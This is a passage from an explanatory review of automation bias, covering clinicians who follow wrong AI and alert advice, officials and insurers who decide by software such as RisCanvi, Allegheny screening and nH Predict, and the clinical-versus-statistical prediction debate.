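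The participants were students, and only 6% had any training in electronic prescribing. The design may also have exaggerated the omission errors. Every case contained exactly one dangerous drug, and the software gave false alerts only in cases where it missed that drug. A student who had dealt with one alert may have believed she had found the problem and stopped looking. A missing alert might mislead people less when there is no false alert alongside it.

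*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a small study in which ten mammogram readers from the British National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with difficult cases and AI errors, which readers would meet much less often in practice.

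### Wrong advice and experienced doctors

Doctors with more training resist wrong advice better, but not reliably. Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

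| Radiologists | Correct rating, right suggestion | Correct rating, wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others, the last column estimates how much the suggestions affected the ratings. It doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with no suggestions. The AI was also simulated, its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. The experiment therefore shows that experts can be misled but gives little idea of how often this happens in practice.

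*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 265 physicians in the United States and Canada. The group consisted of 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays with accompanying advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

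Labelling advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to the radiologists' diagnoses. They rated the advice lower in quality when it had that label, but followed it just as much. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to advice.

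Gaube and colleagues also sorted the physicians by how they handled the two cases with wrong advice:

| | Wrong in both | Right in both | Right in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 27.5% | 28.3% | 44.2% |
| Internal and emergency medicine | 41.7% | 17.3% | 41.0% |

The researchers called the physicians in the first column susceptible, but these physicians may not differ from the others. The figures imply that radiologists were wrong in about half of the cases with wrong advice. If each radiologist had a 50% chance of being wrong in each case, a quarter would have been wrong in both and a quarter right in both, which is close to the actual result. The other physicians were wrong in about 62% of these cases, so the same calculation predicts that 39% would be wrong in both and 14% right in both. Two cases are too few to show whether a physician is especially susceptible to wrong advice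 or was wrong by chance. That may be why the researchers found no personal characteristic that predicted susceptibility.

This experiment has no group without advice either, and some of the X-rays were hard, so some participants would have missed the right diagnosis anyway. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study that did measure unaided accuracy. The review reports that wrong AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

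### Advice from language models

Large language models such as ChatGPT pose the problem in a new form, because they can offer a complete diagnosis in fluent prose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians worked through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

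Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations altered to contain errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the errors had no effect on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the participants who read them, their scores on those three cases fell by about 40 points.

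Again, the comparison is with good advice, not with no advice, so some of the 14-point gap could be a benefit the second group missed. An earlier trial suggests that this benefit may be small. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), half of 50 American physicians had access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. According to Sánchez, these physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The two trials used different cases and models, so they are only loosely comparable, but together they suggest that most of the gap was real harm.

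Goh's trial is evidence of weak influence, because the physicians' scores barely changed even though they had access to a model that far outperformed them. They may have written poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

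*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant saw 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, whose output was deliberately wrong in 11 cases. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then learned whether they had chosen correctly and gained or lost points.

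Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, exactly half, and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones. Overall, 66% of their choices were right, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation. They gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings on average, but often accepted them anyway.

The true acceptance rate for wrong recommendations may have been higher than half, because the researchers counted 50 unrecorded responses as rejections. But the participants came from a paid online panel and self-reported their profession, and diagnosing patients is not most nurses' main job. Some may have accepted a wrong diagnosis because they couldn't tell it was wrong.

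### Why the results conflict

Averaging explains some of the conflict. The trials include patients who would have received the recommended care anyway and patients for whom nobody read the advice. The experiments show advice to nearly everyone and count the cases where it is wrong separately. As the calculation with Kwan's and Kouri's figures showed, a rise of six points across all patients can reflect a much larger influence on decisions where somebody used the tool. This explanation is well supported, but it doesn't account for why doctors in Alabama overrode nearly every alert they saw while radiologists followed so many wrong suggestions.

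Timing might explain the difference, if people resist advice more once they have made up their own minds. The physicians in Gaube's study and the radiologists in Dratsch's saw the advice with the image, before they had formed a view, whereas a drug alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug. In the data sets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people usually answered before seeing the AI's advice, and they switched to wrong advice in only 20% of disagreements.

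Other studies don't fit an explanation based on timing. The kidney-disease alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, before any decision about treatment, yet doctors overrode most of these alerts. Lyell's alerts appeared after the student had entered the drug, and students followed most of the wrong ones. But the students were working from a list that somebody else had written, so a warning did not contradict their own choice. People's responses may depend on whether they already have a view to defend, not on when the alert appears. None of these studies tested this by varying the timing alone.

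Task difficulty plays a limited role in automation bias. Lyell and colleagues asked students to prescribe either three drugs or eight, with more patient information in the eight-drug cases, and interrupted some of them with a calculation. Neither complexity nor interruptions significantly affected automation bias. Having the specific knowledge to spot the error seems to matter more. The physicians in Gaube's study did especially badly with wrong advice on two X-rays where the disease lay in areas that readers are known to overlook.

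Clinicians with more relevant experience or training did better in three studies. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, and in Gaube's, radiologists did better than physicians from other specialties. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, more advanced training was also strongly protective, though the study had only 20 trainees.

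How often the advice is useful probably explains much of the difference in how often clinicians follow it. Most alerts at Erlangen did not matter to the patient, and most at Alabama concerned drugs the patient had taken before. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, the first ten suggestions were all right, and 70% of the later ones were. Doctors at Sanford Health accepted warnings most often where the warnings were most likely to tell them something new.

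This evidence is observational, and two results count against it. Choudhury's participants received advice that was wrong more often than right, and were told after each case whether it had been right, but their trust fell only slightly over the 21 cases. Perhaps 21 cases are too few to form the habit that a doctor acquires over thousands of alerts. In Kwan's review, the 17 trials whose designers had considered alert fatigue did not do clearly better than the rest (the difference was 1.7 points, with a confidence interval from −3.5 to 6.8).

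A tool whose alerts are mostly wrong may still lead people to trust it when it gives no alert. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays in which only 12% of the alerts were correct and the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. These figures imply that about 7% of the patients had sepsis, and that about 95% of the patients who triggered no alert did not have it. A doctor could therefore learn to distrust the alerts but feel reassured when there is none. She would then show both alert fatigue, by overriding most alerts, and omission errors, by overlooking patients the model missed. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

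The difficulty of checking advice may also help explain how far a tool changes what clinicians do. *Cognitive reshaping* cites evidence that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. Sánchez uses the same idea to explain when AI helps. In a colonoscopy, for example, the software marks a spot on the screen and the doctor can look at it straight away. In a trial with 685 patients, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a full diagnosis from GPT-4 takes nearly as much thought as making one, so a physician can't easily tell when to accept it.

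Sánchez hypothesizes that people defer to a tool when its advice is hard to check, but two studies give reason to doubt this. Lyell's students could check a reliable drug reference with one click but still followed most of the wrong alerts. If the hypothesis were right, Goh's physicians should have deferred to GPT-4 and scored well above the 76% they achieved.

A related conjecture is that people mostly do whatever takes the least work. A doctor on a ward already has a plan, so dismissing the alert saves her time, whereas a participant in an experiment has no plan and can finish fastest by agreeing. This would also explain why so many doctors in Shanghai left the wrong default dose of the nasal spray in place. But the conjecture fits these findings partly because it was devised to explain them, and a proper test would have to vary the effort of agreeing and disagreeing separately.

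The difference between simulated and real care can't fully explain why tools vary in how much they change clinicians' decisions. The tool in the colonoscopy trial had a large effect on the care of real patients, while the tool in Goh's trial had hardly any effect on how doctors handled written cases. Still, researchers can't ethically give doctors wrong advice about real patients, so the high rates of following wrong advice all come from simulations. Participants in those simulations risked nothing and saw many more errors than a working doctor would.

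Routine use may also affect how clinicians perform without the tool. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists began using AI in some colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez points out that the patients or the season might explain the drop. If it reflects lost vigilance, a trial comparing doctors with and without AI after its introduction would overstate how much the tool helps.

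### Attempts to reduce automation bias

Telling people to be careful does not seem to be enough. Lyell's students had been told to double-check, and the Pakistani physicians had spent 20 hours learning about AI. Participants in Choudhury's pilot received immediate feedback and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. None of these studies had a comparison group that went without the warning, course or feedback, so these measures may have helped somewhat.

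Many developers hope that explanations will help clinicians catch a tool's mistakes. According to *Cognitive reshaping*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that common methods produce an explanation after the model has made its prediction, and that explanation only approximates how the model reached it. The explanation can therefore sound convincing even when the prediction is wrong.

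Gaube and colleagues suggested showing AI advice only when the physician asks for it. In the Pakistani trial, physicians chose whether to consult ChatGPT, and errors in its advice still did considerable damage. But optional advice might mislead fewer people than advice that appears automatically, since about 30% of the physicians in the trial never looked at it.

The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and the average rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not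 (1.4 to 13.9).

That would make up for roughly half of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, if the two were comparable. The trial tested both cues together, so whether the benchmark figure contributed anything is unknown. The traffic light is also automated advice, and physicians may come to rely on it in the same way. It worked here on errors that researchers had planted, but language models may be worse at recognising the mistakes they tend to make themselves. The light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

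The obvious remedy for alerts is to show fewer. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its drug-allergy alerts by taking account of drugs that patients have already received. They recommend more research before anyone does so, because a record of an earlier dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated it. The remaining alerts also have to cover the dangers that matter, because doctors will more often see no alert at all.

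At Erlangen, pharmacists read the software's alerts and join a ward round once a week. They made 244 recommendations during the study, and doctors accepted 92.2% of them. The pharmacists in Strom's warfarin trial, who intervened over every order the trial covered, had far less success. The Erlangen pharmacists raised only the problems they considered relevant to the patient, and could discuss them in person. Of their 244 recommendations, 158 did not come from an alert.

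## Officials and claims reviewers who decide from a screen

Officials and claims reviewers often know an applicant only through the data on the screen, whereas a doctor who doubts an alert can usually examine the patient. They also handle many similar cases under the same rules. Such work is well suited to fixed decision trees, and some public agencies even let software issue most decisions without anyone signing them.

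### From the counter to the computer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how large Dutch agencies changed in three stages. It starts from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. In a street-level agency, officials judge each case and computers mainly store records. In a screen-level agency, officials type facts into fixed forms, and "digital decision trees" leave them little to decide. In a system-level agency, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and an official looks at one only if the citizen complains or objects.

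Student grants in the Netherlands went through all three stages. Officials once decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. If a shopkeeper kept poor accounts, officials estimated the family's income. But they might also give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education.

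The ministry began to mechanise this work in the mid-1960s. At first, computers only stored data and printed decisions, but automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. A standard letter, for example, required standard categories of decision, and once the agency had settled those, it also knew which facts to ask for. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for the decision, but they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials. By 2002, most students entered the data themselves.

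Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion passed to the people who designed the software. These designers never saw a student's file, but they decided questions the law had left open. For instance, they built one interpretation of the travel expense rules into the software, and an administrative court later rejected it. An official who misread the rule would have affected only her own cases, but the software applied the designers' reading to everyone.

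The two authors also see gains. With software, a decision doesn't depend on whether an official saw someone arrive by car, and they cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But ignoring individual circumstances can also be unfair. Prosecutors could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a road sign had been missing. A 1990 reform introduced fixed fines, and the law no longer allows the reduction.

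The account applies to "decision-making factories", large agencies that handle thousands of cases under if-then rules. It leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

### How much discretion survives

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that the Dutch systems had spread. Computers made 77% of the decisions on child-benefit applications in 2014, and about 90% of those on the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Civil servants handled the rest, such as cases where the software had flagged possible fraud or a child was born abroad. So the software had usually selected the cases that officials still decided.

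The 2020 study also gives reason to doubt that designers now hold the discretion. Both systems had grown over many years, and even the agencies' IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. The successors of the people who chose those rules may be unable to say what they are, let alone reconsider them.

Officials have kept some discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study of inspectors who behaved strategically to protect theirs, and another, by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), which concluded that staff in highly automated agencies still interpreted rules and made choices. Jorna and Wagenaar thought this discretion had become hidden, because managers and legal advisers now saw reports and data instead of talking to the staff.

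In a survey of 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors, De Boer and Raaphorst (2021, *Automation and discretion*) found that inspectors who worked with automated support felt they had less discretion, enforced rules more strictly, and took more account of other people's opinions, such as those of fellow inspectors. However, the loss of perceived discretion did not explain the change in how inspectors enforced the rules, and they conclude that they found no evidence for the theory that automation curtails discretion. That conclusion seems too strong, since the inspectors did feel more constrained. The survey casts doubt on a narrower claim, that automation changes enforcement because officials feel they have less freedom.

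Research on the subject has grown quickly. Busch and Henriksen's *Digital Discretion* reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017, and Johansson's *Research on digital discretion* (2025) reviewed 168. Johansson found that most of the 168 describe "subjectification", which roughly means that officials come to fit the role that new technology and political priorities set for them. Officials can keep some choices and still change in this way, for example by learning to see applicants as sets of scores. He criticises the field for concentrating on how individual officials cope with technology while ignoring the politics behind the policies. Studies that look only at individual officials can find that they still have discretion and miss how much other people had already decided.

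### How often officials depart from a tool

Some information is available on departures from the output of three public tools. According to GISWatch, Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person from a screen, and the software scored each entry from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

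The Polish system was supposed to be advisory, and clerks could refuse the profile it computed. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, clerks overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The ministry had wanted clerks to have the last word, but it also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly, and every override worked against that uniformity.

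Clerks could hardly have challenged the reasoning behind a profile anyway. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that the law had defined which groups could get particular services, and that the profiling system replaced these groups with an algorithm designed by unknown experts, whose rules the government kept secret. Discretion passed to designers here too, but citizens and clerks could no longer look up the rule. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation that studied the system using interviews and statistics from 100 labour offices, recommended that unemployed people be allowed to appeal against their profile.

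Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. The tool estimates the risk that a prisoner will commit violence against himself, commit violence in prison, break the terms of his sentence (for example by not returning from leave), reoffend at all, or reoffend violently. Staff record which risk factors are present, out of 10 in the short version or 43 in the full one, and the software assigns a level to each risk. Validators on the staff then confirm or change the result, which informs decisions about leave and parole. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an official audit of the algorithm, covers 220,672 assessments of 44,605 prisoners from 2010 to 2021. These include 104,604 full assessments, 70,270 short ones, and 45,798 that marked a prisoner's release.

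Validators are often said to agree with the RisCanvi algorithm 95% of the time. The figure comes from Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice department official responsible for the system. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes him as saying that the two match "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is his estimate, not a count from the records, and it is unclear whether a "case" is a whole assessment or one of the five risk levels in it. If validators accepted 95% of the individual risk levels, and their changes were independent of each other, they would leave all five levels unchanged in only 77% of assessments.

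The estimate may also hide how often validators change "high" results, which matter most. Dribia Data Research found that most results were "low" for every type of risk. If 10% of results were "high" and validators changed half of those but accepted everything else, they would still agree with the algorithm 95% of the time.

The best evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will end up in care is 18 or higher, the screen labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding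 those the county must investigate by law.

Call workers sent 66% of the reports labelled "mandatory" for investigation and did not follow the label for the rest. The study does not give the number of labelled reports. The tool still had some influence. Workers investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the label before the tool was introduced, and 71% of qualifying reports afterwards. If nothing else changed, and the tool led nobody to close a report they would otherwise have investigated, it changed the decision for about 31% of the reports that workers would otherwise have closed (13 of 42 percentage points). Some of those reports did not display the label, so its influence may have been greater where it appeared.

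Because of a software fault, some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so some of the scores that workers saw were too high or too low, though usually only slightly. The researchers could therefore compare the score on the screen with the one that the tool should have shown. Workers investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had mistakenly labeled "mandatory".

The gap between 66% and 57% shows that workers used information other than the score, but it doesn't prove that they spotted the errors. Reports with a mistaken label were less serious on average by the tool's own measure, so workers who knew nothing of the fault would probably have investigated fewer of them anyway. The results for scores that were too low are more striking. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around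 30% of the others. After visiting the families, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports and 15% of the others. Workers were therefore responding to real signs of trouble, not just reproducing a score they could not see.

| Tool | Share of results that staff departed from | Basis for the figure | What a departure involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Just under 1% | Early statistics | Refusing the profile on the screen |
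| RisCanvi | 5% or less | An official's estimate | A validator changing the risk level |
| Allegheny screening | 34% | Reports shown as "mandatory", August 2016 to December 2017 | Getting a supervisor's approval |

Part of the difference may arise because the Allegheny figure covers only reports at the top of the scale, while the other two cover all results, including the many that nobody would dispute. A clerk who agreed with the tool might also have chosen the same profile alone, so agreement does not prove influence. Still, staff departed most often from the only one of the three tools that required them to ask permission, so a formal obstacle evidently does not explain why departures from the other two are rare.

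### Claims review by American health insurers

Two disputes in the United States concern people who decide whether an insurer pays. One is about PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which the insurer Cigna uses to check bills. The software follows a fixed path with one branch. It looks up the diagnosis on a claim in a list of those for which Cigna covers the treatment. If the diagnosis isn't there, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor to sign the refusal.

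ProPublica reported in March 2023, citing internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna objected to the report. It describes the system, PxDx, as simple sorting software that involves no AI and helps the company pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also points out that the review takes place after treatment, so a refusal doesn't deny anyone care, although it may leave the patient with the bill.

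In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California. They allege that its doctors did not carry out the individual medical review their insurance plans required. In March 2025, the judge allowed part of the case to continue.

The other dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group company. It predicts how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing her with earlier patients. In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company relied on these predictions to cut off payment against the advice of patients' own doctors, and that it told employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length.

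The lawsuit also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. By those numbers, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be far below 90%, but it could also be high and go unnoticed because so few patients appeal.

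UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which the company says follow the criteria of Medicare (the federal insurance programme for older people) and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several of the claims but let the families pursue the allegation that UnitedHealth broke its contract, because it had said in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The 2025 rulings in both lawsuits settled which claims could go forward, and neither judge found that software had controlled the decisions.

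In October 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had access to company records, reported that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits the families' account, but a stricter policy applied by people could also have produced it. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need to know how reviewers decided similar cases for which the software made different predictions.

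### Why departures are rare

Lack of time is the most obvious reason, since no reviewer can open a file in 1.2 seconds. Staff in Catalan prisons face similar but milder time pressure. For *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, Alemán Aróstegui (2023) carried out 20 interviews in 2022, ten of them with current or recent members of the teams that complete the assessments in two prisons. All ten complained that RisCanvi had added considerably to their work and that they had too little time to do it properly. Staff also have a strong reason to finish quickly, because a prison board postpones decisions on leave or parole if there is no up-to-date assessment. Some told her that they turn assessments out "como churros" (like fritters), and one said that people automate the work to survive.

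A validator can compare the RisCanvi result with the recorded risk factors, but will learn little from the comparison if a colleague filled those in mechanically. Some staff had also begun using the system before their training, which in some cases came about two months later.

Targets can limit a reviewer's discretion even more than a shortage of time. If nH Predict forecasts a stay of 20 days, a target of staying within 1% of the forecast allows a deviation of less than five hours. An employee with such a target could read the whole file and conclude that the patient needs another week, but could not recommend it without missing the target. Whether UnitedHealth imposed the target is for the court to establish, but the narrow margin explains why the allegation matters so much to the case.

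Blame discourages officials from departing from the system's output, because they are more likely to be blamed for their own mistakes than for the system's mistakes that they accept. For example, a Polish clerk might be 70% sure that a profile is wrong. If she changes it, there is a 30% chance that she has made a mistake that can be traced to her. If she accepts it, there is a 70% chance that the applicant gets the wrong help, but she has followed the system and nobody is likely to ask her why. Accepting the profile is therefore safer for her, even though changing it would be better for the applicant. Some of the Catalan staff suspected that the administration had introduced RisCanvi mainly for this kind of protection, to have a justification if a prisoner reoffended.

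Having to justify an override does not necessarily have the same effect in every agency. In Allegheny, a supervisor had to approve the decision before it took effect and so shared responsibility for it, whereas the Polish clerks feared that a supervisor might question them afterwards. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two override rates, but no study has tested that, and the agencies differed in many other ways.

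De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why Allegheny's workers did so well. The workers heard the call themselves, and they had the access and the time to look up the family's history in the county's data system, which held the correct information even when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether later recruits would manage as well. A worker who has only seen reports with a score may not know what to look for without one.

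The tool's screen may have helped by showing a score without any explanation or underlying figures. If it had listed the figures, workers might have noticed the zeros, but De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might equally have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records.

### Changing the answers instead

Officials who can't easily reject a result can often change what goes into it. Zouridis and colleagues write that once officials mainly typed forms into a computer, the discretion they had left was to interpret the information, or to manipulate it to reach the outcome they wanted. They note that this is easier where the law is complex, because more of the answers depend on judgement.

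In the points system that RisCanvi uses, a single answer can change the risk level. Dribia Data Research's audit lists the weights for one of RisCanvi's short assessments, which estimates the risk of violence inside the prison. A total below 5 counts as low risk. The third column of the table shows the audit's example, and the last column shows the same case if a staff member also answers "yes" to the question about drugs or alcohol.

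| Entry | Points | Audit's example | One answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convicted, not awaiting trial | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Behaviour problems in prison | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Problems with drugs or alcohol | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lack of money | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **2 (low)** | **5 (high)** |

A psychologist can influence the result without being dishonest. If a prisoner drank heavily ten years ago, one psychologist might record a problem with alcohol and another might not. A psychologist who already thinks the man is dangerous may well lean towards "yes". The software would then return the level she expected, the validator would see a result that fits the answers, and the case would count among the 95% in which the staff's judgment matches the algorithm's result. The design permits this, but the example doesn't show how often Catalan staff do it.

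Override rates don't count disagreements that staff settle this way. To detect them, researchers would have to check the entries against independent evidence, such as a recording of the interview. They could also look for totals that cluster just above or below a cut-off, which would be unlikely if staff answered without regard to the result.

Unlike an override, changing an answer takes an official only a few seconds, needs no approval and leaves nothing for a supervisor to question. It can also make up for a gap in the tool, such as a form with no box for an applicant's actual circumstances. But officials can also use it to act on prejudice. The Dutch official who thought that students with cars needed no grant could have entered a higher estimate of the parents' income, and the record would have shown an ordinary calculation.

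Managers can prevent officials from adjusting answers by taking data directly from other records. Dribia Data Research notes that RisCanvi isn't fully connected to the prison system's other data, so the software cannot check entries automatically. The Dutch child-benefit and tax systems work largely from data that other organisations supply. Officials there have fewer answers to adjust, but a mistake in the source data enters the decision unless the citizen notices it.

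An adjusted answer can also have effects that the official did not intend. In Catalonia, the risk factors help determine a prisoner's treatment plan, so recording a drug problem to raise his risk level could also send him to a drug programme. In the Dutch systems, agencies use each other's decisions as data. Zouridis and colleagues found that staff sometimes could not delete a coded decision even after the agency had withdrawn it, and could only add a note that it was wrong.

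## Whether departing from the tool's answer improves the decision

An official who changes an answer to get the result she wants may be correcting the tool's mistake or making one of her own, and so may a doctor who dismisses an alert. There is a serious case for allowing neither and making the tool's answer binding:

1. On average, explicit rules predict at least as well as experts who work without them.
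2. People who may override a rule tend to do so in the wrong cases.
3. The rule covers the case at hand.
4. So people should follow the rule.

### Rules against experts

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, made the first premise famous. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a recruit will finish training. One is for an expert to judge the facts, and the other is to apply a formula, which gives the same prediction from the same facts whoever uses it. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better.

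Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 such studies in a meta-analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, they did substantially better than experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%, with near-ties in the rest. In a later preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the experts' share even lower, at no more than 5%.

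The usual explanation is that a formula is consistent, whereas an expert may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. A thesis on pricing, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, applies this idea at an aluminium company. Its author built a model of each salesperson using only that person's own past prices, then showed the salespeople what their models would charge. The recommendations raised profits in a field experiment.

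Computerised protocols in intensive care aim for the same consistency. East and colleagues (1999) tested one for setting ventilators in a randomised trial of 200 patients with severe lung failure at ten American medical centres. The software issued 38,546 instructions, and staff followed 94% of them. Patients treated under the protocol had less organ failure and fewer lung injuries from overstretching, but their survival rate was not significantly higher. Because staff could and did decline roughly 2,300 instructions, the trial shows the value of a detailed protocol that people usually follow, but it did not test a binding one.

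Rules do less well in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules rarely outperformed clinicians' judgement. Where one method missed fewer cases of disease, it generally also raised more false alarms. No rule both missed a smaller share of cases and cleared more patients in any comparison. Clinicians can examine the patient and follow up on an odd finding, which may explain why they do better here than in the studies Meehl collected.

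The evidence for formulas also doesn't necessarily apply to fixed paths. Most of the formulas came from statistics on past outcomes, while a committee can write a flowchart without checking it against outcomes. At Erlangen, pharmacists judged only 16% of the alerts they assessed to be both correct and relevant. A doctor who dismissed all of those alerts would have been right far more often than one who followed them all. The premise therefore has to be established for each tool.

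### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the best-known objection to following a rule in every case. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the records used to build it, but no sensible person would still rely on its prediction.

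Mulder, the invented patient on a blood thinner, is a similar case, because the stomach-protection tree doesn't really cover her. A doctor who adds protection is using a fact that the tree leaves out, rather than reweighing age and daily use, which the tree already includes.

The broken leg is such a good reason to depart from the tool's answer because anyone can verify it and it almost settles the question by itself. A recruiter who is impressed by an applicant's confidence also has information that a test lacks, but may not know how well confidence predicts good work. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and overturn more correct predictions than incorrect ones.

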